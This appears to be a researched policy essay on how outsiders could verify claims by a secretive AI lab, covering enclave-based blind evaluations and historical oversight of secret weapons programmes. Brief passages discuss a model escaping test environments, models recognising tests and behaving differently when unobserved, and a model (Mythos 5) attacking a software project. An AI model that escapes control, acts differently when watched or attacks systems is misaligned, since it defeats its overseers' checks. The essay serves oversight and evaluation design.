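Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried an early version in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes. The computer ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

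The first test with real secrets took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes the software that coordinated the tests.

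Trask and colleagues report no score for the model, so the pilot is evidence only that the method can work between two real organisations. They acknowledge that no outsider could inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, a limit AVERI accepted. They also acknowledge that the enclave ran in Google's cloud and that Google's services checked the attestation. An outsider therefore still had to trust Google at several points to learn about a Google model.

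SSI could rent an enclave from a cloud company with no stake in it, but the enclave would probably use chips from Nvidia, which is an SSI investor. Nvidia seems unlikely to issue a false certificate, because that would endanger its business with every other customer. The size of the model is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step.

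An enclave can also fail without any dishonesty. Security researchers have found ways to break some of them, and mistakes in the surrounding software are common. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in an enclave system built for a very large messaging service. Eight of them were serious and could have let attackers get around its privacy protections. (TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.)

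*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties want to trust only the cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust the hardware. Enclaves are also faster, which matters for a frontier lab. The pilot's designers put an enclave's extra computing at under 5%, while Sable's proofs took at least 41 times as long as running the model.

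### A worked example

Suppose a secretive lab wants to show that its strongest model can't break out of a standard test environment. The UK institute writes the test, and neither side shows the other anything valuable.

1. The institute writes 300 escape tasks and publishes a hash of them. The lab publishes a hash of its model's weights. Both hashes go into a public log with the date.
2. The two sides agree on the program that will run the tasks and count the escapes. They publish it, along with the result that would count as a failure.
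3. A cloud company that neither side owns starts an enclave with that program. Each side checks the attestation.
4. The lab sends the weights and the institute sends the tasks, both encrypted. The program hashes what it receives and stops if either hash differs from the one in the log.
5. The program runs the tasks, deletes everything and releases one signed line: the hashes of the model, test and program, the date, and "0 escapes in 300".

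A journalist could check the signature and compare the hashes on an ordinary laptop. If the 300 tasks are a fair sample, a model that escaped from more than 1% of such tasks would have less than a 5% chance of getting this result.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built something close to this for Llama 3.1, a public model. Running the model in their enclave, which used ordinary processors, cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and the compressed version scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original. A lab that tested a compressed copy might therefore make its model look less capable than it is.

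### What can still go wrong

The signed line identifies the weights that ran, but the lab might have a stronger model that it did not submit. The institute would have to find a hidden model by other means, such as comparing suppliers' chip-hours with the lab's list of models. The lab could also submit a version trained to refuse hacking tasks, which might succeed at them after a little more training. To address this, the institute could have the enclave fine-tune the model before the test.

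Schnabl and colleagues also designed a check in which a user's enclave loads a model only if its hash matches that of a model with a published test result. They intended it for customers, but if a lab's staff worked through the same kind of enclave, an inspector could confirm that they were using the tested model.

The lab might know the test in advance. A hash shows that the tasks did not change, but not that they were kept secret before the institute published the hash. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The pilot used questions that no model had processed, which helps, though a lab can still train on similar ones. An enclave also keeps the questions hidden afterwards, so the institute can use them again. In *zkLLMPoT* the lab sees the questions as soon as it has to answer them.

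A lab could also test many times and publish the best result. Trask and colleagues mention one leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. In their system, the enclave's host can switch it off, so a lab hosting it could stop a run that was going badly. To prevent this, the log would have to record each run when it starts.

Even an honest result on a secret test may have little to do with safety. MLCommons warned about an early version of its benchmark that a good score does not mean a model is safe, "simply that we have not identified critical safety weaknesses". The pilot's questions covered subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and chemical weapons, which matter when strangers use a chatbot, but SSI's model has no such users. This kind of benchmark does not directly measure the model's main dangers, which are theft,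 escape and what it might do inside the lab.

Releasing only a score also loses information. AISI learned from the records of a run how Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. If an enclave had released only the number of tasks completed, AISI would not have seen the attack. In the August pilot, AVERI's staff could read the answers, which is a sensible compromise, but outsiders learn a little more about the model from every transcript that leaves the enclave.

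### Simpler routes

A lab that finds these methods too elaborate could hire an auditor, show them everything under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish only a verdict. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims. The verdict could be as short as "the lab followed its rule on internal use". Outsiders would have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, particularly if the lab paid for the audit.

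Readers can judge an auditor's verdict better if the auditor publishes the scope of its review. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a system for processing personal data with AI. Its public summary reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review and lists what they examined. It also states that they did not examine the phone apps or the platform built on AMD's enclave technology, so readers know not to rely on the review for those.

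A lab could also publish its decision rules and keep its results secret. A rule might read: "If a model escapes in more than 1% of tests, staff stop using it until the safety lead approves a fix in writing." Publishing the rule would not show that the lab obeyed it, but an employee or auditor could compare it with what the lab did. SSI could do this now, and it would make its promise that safety will stay ahead much less vague.

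Escrow is useful when a lab might destroy documents. The lab deposits test reports and approval memos with a law firm or another neutral holder, which releases them on a stated trigger, such as a serious accident, a court order or a date five years away. Software companies already escrow source code so that customers can get it if the company fails. The holder needs no knowledge of AI, but can't tell whether the deposit is complete. Publishing a hash of each document would at least stop the lab from swapping one later unnoticed.

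Government testers can protect their questions without cryptography by keeping them on their own computers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. This requires the lab to let the government run its model, which SSI might refuse. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure testing methods, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

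### Which of the five claims a lab could prove now

| Claim | What a lab could prove today | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A particular model got a particular score on a hidden test | That it lacks abilities the test missed, or that the lab has no stronger model |
| Behaviour | Nobody has altered the monitoring logs since the lab published their hash | That the logs are complete, or that the model behaves well when it sees no sign of a test |
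| Security | An enclave ran approved software and kept the weights encrypted | That no other copy of the weights exists |
| Process | An approval memo existed before the training run began | That the person who signed it had read the evidence |
| Insulation | A contract shown to an auditor is the one the lab hashed on a given date | That there is no side agreement or informal pressure |

The process claim is the easiest to support now. SSI could hash its approvals today at almost no cost, and an auditor could later compare the dates with the chip suppliers' records. Insulation depends mostly on contracts, so an independent law firm's verdict would be better evidence for that claim than any cryptography.

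The technology for proving claims about a model's capabilities is nearly ready, and good tests exist for some abilities, such as hacking. A low score is more informative if the testers could fine-tune the model first, so a lab that allowed this inside an enclave would give outsiders much better evidence.

Security depends only partly on computation. An enclave can protect the weights while a model runs, but a thief might copy them from a backup or bribe someone who has a key. A report from a hired team of attackers would cover more of these dangers, and the lab could publish a hash of the report before fixing the faults it describes.

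There is no agreed test of a model's behaviour whose result a lab could prove. Running AISI's tests in an enclave would have produced signed scores for Anthropic's newer models, but AISI would still not know whether the models had recognised the tests.

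## How inspectors and legislatures have overseen secret research programmes

Most of the cryptographic methods a secretive lab could use are only a few years old, but governments have been trying to check secret research since the 1940s. Like anyone judging SSI, their inspectors and legislators had to get evidence from people who had reasons not to show it.

### The few members of Congress who knew

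The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion. Congress paid for it, but only seven or eight lawmakers knew about it, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders hid the money in larger spending bills and told colleagues that it was part of the war effort and beyond questioning. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war contracts, asked about the project's costs but stopped when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to. Truman learned what the project was only after becoming president in April 1945.

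In a War Department memo, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) wrote that he and General George Marshall had testified about the Manhattan Project only in closed sessions and off the record, but that members of Congress had also heard a good deal about it from their constituents. The project employed about 120,000 people, compared with about 50 at SSI.

The lawmakers who knew about the Manhattan Project could judge whether Stimson seemed trustworthy, but they had no staff who could tell them whether the project was safe or likely to work. An investor who gets a private briefing from SSI without bringing an expert is in much the same position.

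Congress now has a formal version of this arrangement for special access programmes, the Pentagon's most tightly guarded projects. The statute, which GovInfo reproduces, requires the defence secretary to report on them to the defence committees by March 1 each year. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, no programme may start until 30 days after the committees have received notice. The secretary may also leave harmful details out of the reports, but must give them, with the reason, to the chairman and senior opposition member of each committee. That is eight people, or twelve if the leaders of the two defence spending subcommittees count separately. The agency that maintains nuclear weapons has a similar rule (FindLaw's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*).

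The 30-day rule would be useful for AI because it applies when a programme starts, whether or not the programme leads to a product or a release. A lab could be required to give the same notice before a large training run.

### What the Church Committee found

Oversight of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was looser. In 1953 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee to supervise it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence*, but the two chambers kept to informal arrangements. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) says both parties generally favoured little oversight. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few members with access, said the CIA was willing to talk but he would rather not know some of what it could tell him.

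This arrangement ended after Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up an investigation under Frank Church. His committee uncovered assassination plots against foreign leaders and years of illegal surveillance. It also found that the CIA had kept enough shellfish toxin to kill thousands of people, in violation of a presidential order (*Church Committee Created*). The stock weighed about 11 grams, so no outsider could have found it by looking for a factory or a large budget.

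The Church Committee's final report ran to 2,702 pages, and the senators published it although President Gerald Ford wanted them to release only a summary (Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021)). But they could not read everything, because in 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered staff to destroy the files on experiments in which the agency gave people LSD and other drugs, often without their knowledge. About 20,000 documents survived because the agency had stored them with its financial records, and they were found in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request. Financial records may therefore preserve evidence that researchers have destroyed, which is a good reason to compare a lab's bills with its own history of its training runs.

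Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees, and a 1980 law required the agencies to keep them fully informed, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The law still let presidents limit the most sensitive briefings to a few leaders. In 2003 one of those leaders, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times two years later.

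Overseers who had access to secret programmes but lacked expertise failed in the 1940s and again in the 2000s. The Church Committee did better because it had about 150 staff and the power to demand documents.

### The Soviet programme that a treaty missed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or making biological weapons, but it provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons work. Nearly 50 institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites (Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*). Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Its cover was plausible because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a weapon or a vaccine.

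In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and the two governments argued about it for a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading expert on biological weapons, found it plausible.

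Meselson changed his mind after he took a team to the city in 1992. The Soviet security service had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team mapped where the victims had been. Most had worked or lived in a narrow zone from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

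Until 1989, this accident was the best public evidence that the programme existed. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to show that, after Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, Soviet officials decided to go on hiding the programme and gave even their own president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of it. When Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, delivered a draft of the official denial, a deputy foreign minister said he knew none of it was true (CISSM, 2013). SSI's investors and directors face a similar risk, because people who run a secret programme may also mislead those in charge.

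British and American experts first visited the Soviet institutes in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and prepared explanations, but the visitors left more suspicious. Alibekov, now Ken Alibek, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that they found dents in the steel walls of a chamber for testing explosives, which their hosts blamed on workmen with hammers. The visitors knew what the chamber was for, so the weak excuse added to their suspicions. That December Alibekov joined a return visit to American sites and concluded that the United States had no biological weapons programme, contrary to what his superiors had always told him. He defected in 1992.

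Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation that year and ordered the work to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on further visits and an exchange of information, in a joint statement reproduced by FAS. David Franz, an American participant, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that negotiators in Moscow in 1994 haggled over how many laboratories each side could see and what each could cover up. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British inspector, as saying that the process proved Soviet violations but "failed dramatically" because Russia never gave a full account. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the military institutes are still closed and that Russian officials have gone back to denying that the programme was offensive.

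Almost everything outsiders know about the Soviet programme came from people who worked in its civilian part. Even managers there were not cleared to know about decisions at the top, so the public still has no full account of why Soviet leaders built it.

### Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors answer their question while the site protects its unrelated secrets. Managed access applies mainly to challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty and inspectors can go to any site, declared or not (Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

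*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the rules for inspecting a site suspected of violating the treaty. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Once they are inside, the two sides negotiate access to each place. The state must grant as much access as it can, and if it refuses to show something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. Several of the measures that protect sensitive information during these inspections would also work at an AI lab.

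| Measure in the treaty | Possible version at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Staff put covers over sensitive equipment | Staff black out the parts of the code that reveal a new training method |
| Sample analysis reports only whether banned chemicals are present | A test program reports only whether the model completed a named dangerous task |
| Inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random | Inspectors choose a set number of research projects at random |
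| One inspector alone enters the most sensitive area | One inspector alone reads the most sensitive training logs |
| The state offers other evidence for anything it keeps closed | Staff run the inspectors' search on a closed file and show them the result |

Random inspection is more likely to find a violation whose traces are spread across many projects. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, five of which contain traces of an undeclared training run. Inspectors who open 20 projects at random have about a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five. If the lab has kept all the traces in one project, the chance is 20%.

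The timetable would suit AI badly, because a lab could delete a model's weights in minutes, whereas traces of nerve agent can stay in a building for years. While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors may log and search vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people, who could carry out a trillion-parameter model on one two-terabyte drive. Inspectors would need an AI lab to preserve its records permanently, or at least to freeze them as soon as it received notice.

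No state has ever requested a challenge inspection from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. States have preferred less confrontational missions, and publicly accusing another government is politically risky. Routine inspections need no accusation, and the OPCW carried out 200 of them at industrial sites in 2024 (UNODA).

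The treaty has also failed against a determined cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW supervised its destruction. The OPCW suspected gaps in the declaration for years but could not resolve them until the government fell in December 2024 and inspectors got much better access. By July 2025 the OPCW (2025) had no doubt that the old government had continuously tried to mislead it, and inspectors have since found dozens of undeclared munitions (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

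### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. It took them apart in 1990 and 1991, then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It declared its stock of highly enriched uranium but, as the treaty allowed, did not say where the uranium came from.

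The inspectors started by accounting for the uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, and an enrichment plant separates it into a richer product and a poorer waste without creating or destroying any. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium and declares that it made 5 kilograms of product at 90%. The natural uranium contained 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235 and the product contains 4.5, so the waste should contain 2.61. If measurements find only 1.99 there, 0.62 kilograms are missing, enough for almost 0.7 kilograms of undeclared bomb material.

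In 1992 the IAEA reported apparent discrepancies of this kind at two plants, but no evidence that South Africa's list was incomplete. The report did not mention a weapons programme (Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built bombs and invited the inspectors to see everything. A list of current materials can therefore be accurate and still leave out the most important part of a programme's history. An inspector at SSI should ask about deleted models as well as existing ones.

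The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the work that followed. By September, inspectors had reviewed thousands of plant records and explained most of the gap at the plant that had made the bomb material. They compared the uranium accounts of the atomic energy company with those of the arms company that had assembled the bombs, and matched the numbers on surviving components to logbooks. South Africa opened every site the inspectors asked to see, and they watched workers fill two test shafts with sand and concrete. They concluded that all the bomb uranium had come back.

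Kelley (2023), who investigated South Africa's nuclear weapons for the IAEA, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the country did not let inspectors ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have carried the bombs. He thinks these limits were reasonable and did not hinder the inspection. Checking the weapons themselves took only about 30 person-days.

The verification of South Africa's nuclear disarmament succeeded, but it had weaknesses. The government finished destroying most of its classified weapons documents the day before de Klerk's announcement, so the inspectors could not check the full design history. Kelley's first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analysed. The IAEA then lost its own files on the daily work, and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that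 all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

South Africa had also decided to give up its weapons before any inspector arrived, but Iraq had not. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, but the IAEA was inspecting the sites that Iraq declared. It did not know that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing refined uranium ore, although American intelligence did. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq still deceived them for years, but they eventually documented the programme thoroughly.

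### A safety board that cannot give orders

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board checks whether permitted secret work is safe, whereas all the checks above looked for forbidden work. Its task is closer to what a frontier lab needs. Congress created the Board in 1988. For decades before that, the Department of Energy and its predecessors had both run the American nuclear weapons plants and judged their safety.

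The Board has up to five members, no more than three from one political party, and a staff of roughly 100, many of them engineers. It has inspectors stationed at major sites, and its people have the clearances to read secret documents. When they find a serious hazard, the process runs as follows:

1. The Board sends the energy secretary a recommendation and publishes it, leaving out classified details.
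2. The secretary must accept or reject it in public by a deadline, normally 45 days.
3. If the secretary rejects it, the Board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.
4. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan for carrying it out.
5. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation also goes to the president.

The Board cannot shut a plant or fine anyone. Its influence depends on the secretary's reluctance to publicly reject expert advice and then answer for an accident. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the plutonium building in Los Alamos could expose people nearby to more than 100 times the department's guideline radiation dose. The department accepted the recommendation and strengthened the building, but the Board kept questioning its earthquake resistance for years.

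The Board's oversight is weakest on access. In 2018 the department issued an order that limited the information and facilities it had to open to the Board. The Board objected publicly, but it had little power of its own to win the dispute and needed Congress's support. In December 2019 Congress changed the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access".

A similar board for frontier labs could publish a warning such as "the lab has no tested way to shut down its research agents" without revealing how the agents work. It would need a wider remit than the original board, which covers the safety of the plants but not of the weapons, because the main hazard in an AI lab is the model. SSI's chief executive would also need a duty to reply to the board's safety recommendations, which only legislation could create.

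### What the successful checks had in common

The checks that worked usually had several advantages at once, and an AI lab offers some of them.

OPCW inspectors and the Safety Board have a legal right of entry. South Africa invited inspectors to see its weapons sites voluntarily, so a legal right is not always necessary, but an organisation is unlikely to send such an invitation unless it has already decided to disclose its secrets. No American official has a routine right to enter SSI, and the EU's powers probably do not reach it. Kelley argues that the IAEA has in practice forfeited its power to call special inspections by almost never using it. A law on AI labs should therefore require regular visits.

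Measuring something physical can reveal gaps in a secret programme's account of itself. Uranium accounts pointed to a gap in South Africa before anyone confessed. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing. Suppose SSI's suppliers report 100 million Blackwell chip-hours, and SSI's records explain 60 million as training runs and 30 million as experiments. At the speeds assumed earlier, the unexplained 10 million would be enough for about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is too little for a frontier model under California's law but more than three times the EU's threshold, so inspectors could ask what those chip-hours were used for.

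Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and pathologists in Sverdlovsk saved medical evidence of the 1979 anthrax outbreak. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the defectors, had to leave his country. A researcher who spoke out about Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would risk a lawsuit, their shares and their career. California's whistleblower rules would protect only some of SSI's researchers, and the lab is so small that it has few potential witnesses.

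Several independent sources, including wind records, autopsies, a map of the victims and Yeltsin's admission, supported the conclusion that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a military facility. For Safe Superintelligence (SSI), suppliers, investors, former staff and auditors could each provide some of the evidence. But Nvidia and reportedly Alphabet are both suppliers and investors, so their accounts are less independent than they look.

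### Is there anything to count?

Critics can object that these comparisons fail at the most important point, because AI has nothing like fissile material. A simple uranium bomb needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which only a large and unusual plant can make. A model is a file that a lab can copy easily, store anywhere and delete without leaving residue. The chips that trained it also do ordinary work, and the computing needed to train a model falls each year as methods improve. If the critics are right, AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the accounting that made it possible to check South Africa's programme.

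Most of this is true of a finished model, but training one still takes thousands of scarce chips. Inspectors can therefore use suppliers' bills to estimate how much training a lab could have done, but not to find out where the resulting weights have gone.

Biological weapons programmes give inspectors little to count. Bacteria can be grown from a tiny sample, much as model weights can be copied, and the equipment also has peaceful uses. Outsiders did learn the truth about Biopreparat, the secret Soviet programme, but it took an accident, two senior defectors and the end of the Soviet Union, about 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. That is too slow for AI, whose abilities change within months.

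The Safety Board's work suggests a more practical reply to the fissile-material objection. Without a complete inventory, the Board can still examine whether a building would survive an earthquake or whether workers follow their own rules. Inspectors at a lab could likewise check who can copy the weights and what happens when a model breaks a rule, even if they could not prove that no other model existed. They would learn more about security and process than about the lab's most dangerous capability. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt any promise to detect a hidden model, but a weak reason to reject routine safety inspection.

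### When the secret belongs to a company

Most of these secrets belonged to states, and a company is easier to compel in several ways. Iraq could refuse inspectors at the risk of war, but SSI cannot defy an American court for long. Governments already send inspectors into private factories. Britain does so under its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, as the energy department's guidance to firms explains (DESNZ, 2016). In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but that inspectors can get one without evidence of a crime.

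Congress can also demand a company's documents. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified-advertising site it suspected of helping sex traffickers. The company refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to go to court, and the court ordered it to comply. The documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. A committee could similarly demand SSI's incident records, but the Backpage case took well over a year, and the demand would produce nothing if SSI had kept no records.

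Other differences favour the company. A secret government programme has to ask a legislature for money, which gives lawmakers regular chances to question it, but SSI raises its money from investors. A company can also move work to another country, or be sold along with its records. It can object that inspectors might leak its methods to competitors, an objection that has influenced governments before. The American drug industry became wary of foreign inspectors after Russian experts visited Pfizer plants during the exchanges of the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose confidential business information.

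If SSI took on classified defence work, part of its research would become a state secret, and staff who revealed it could go to prison. The government could then see much more of the lab than it does now, but journalists, investors and most members of Congress might see even less.
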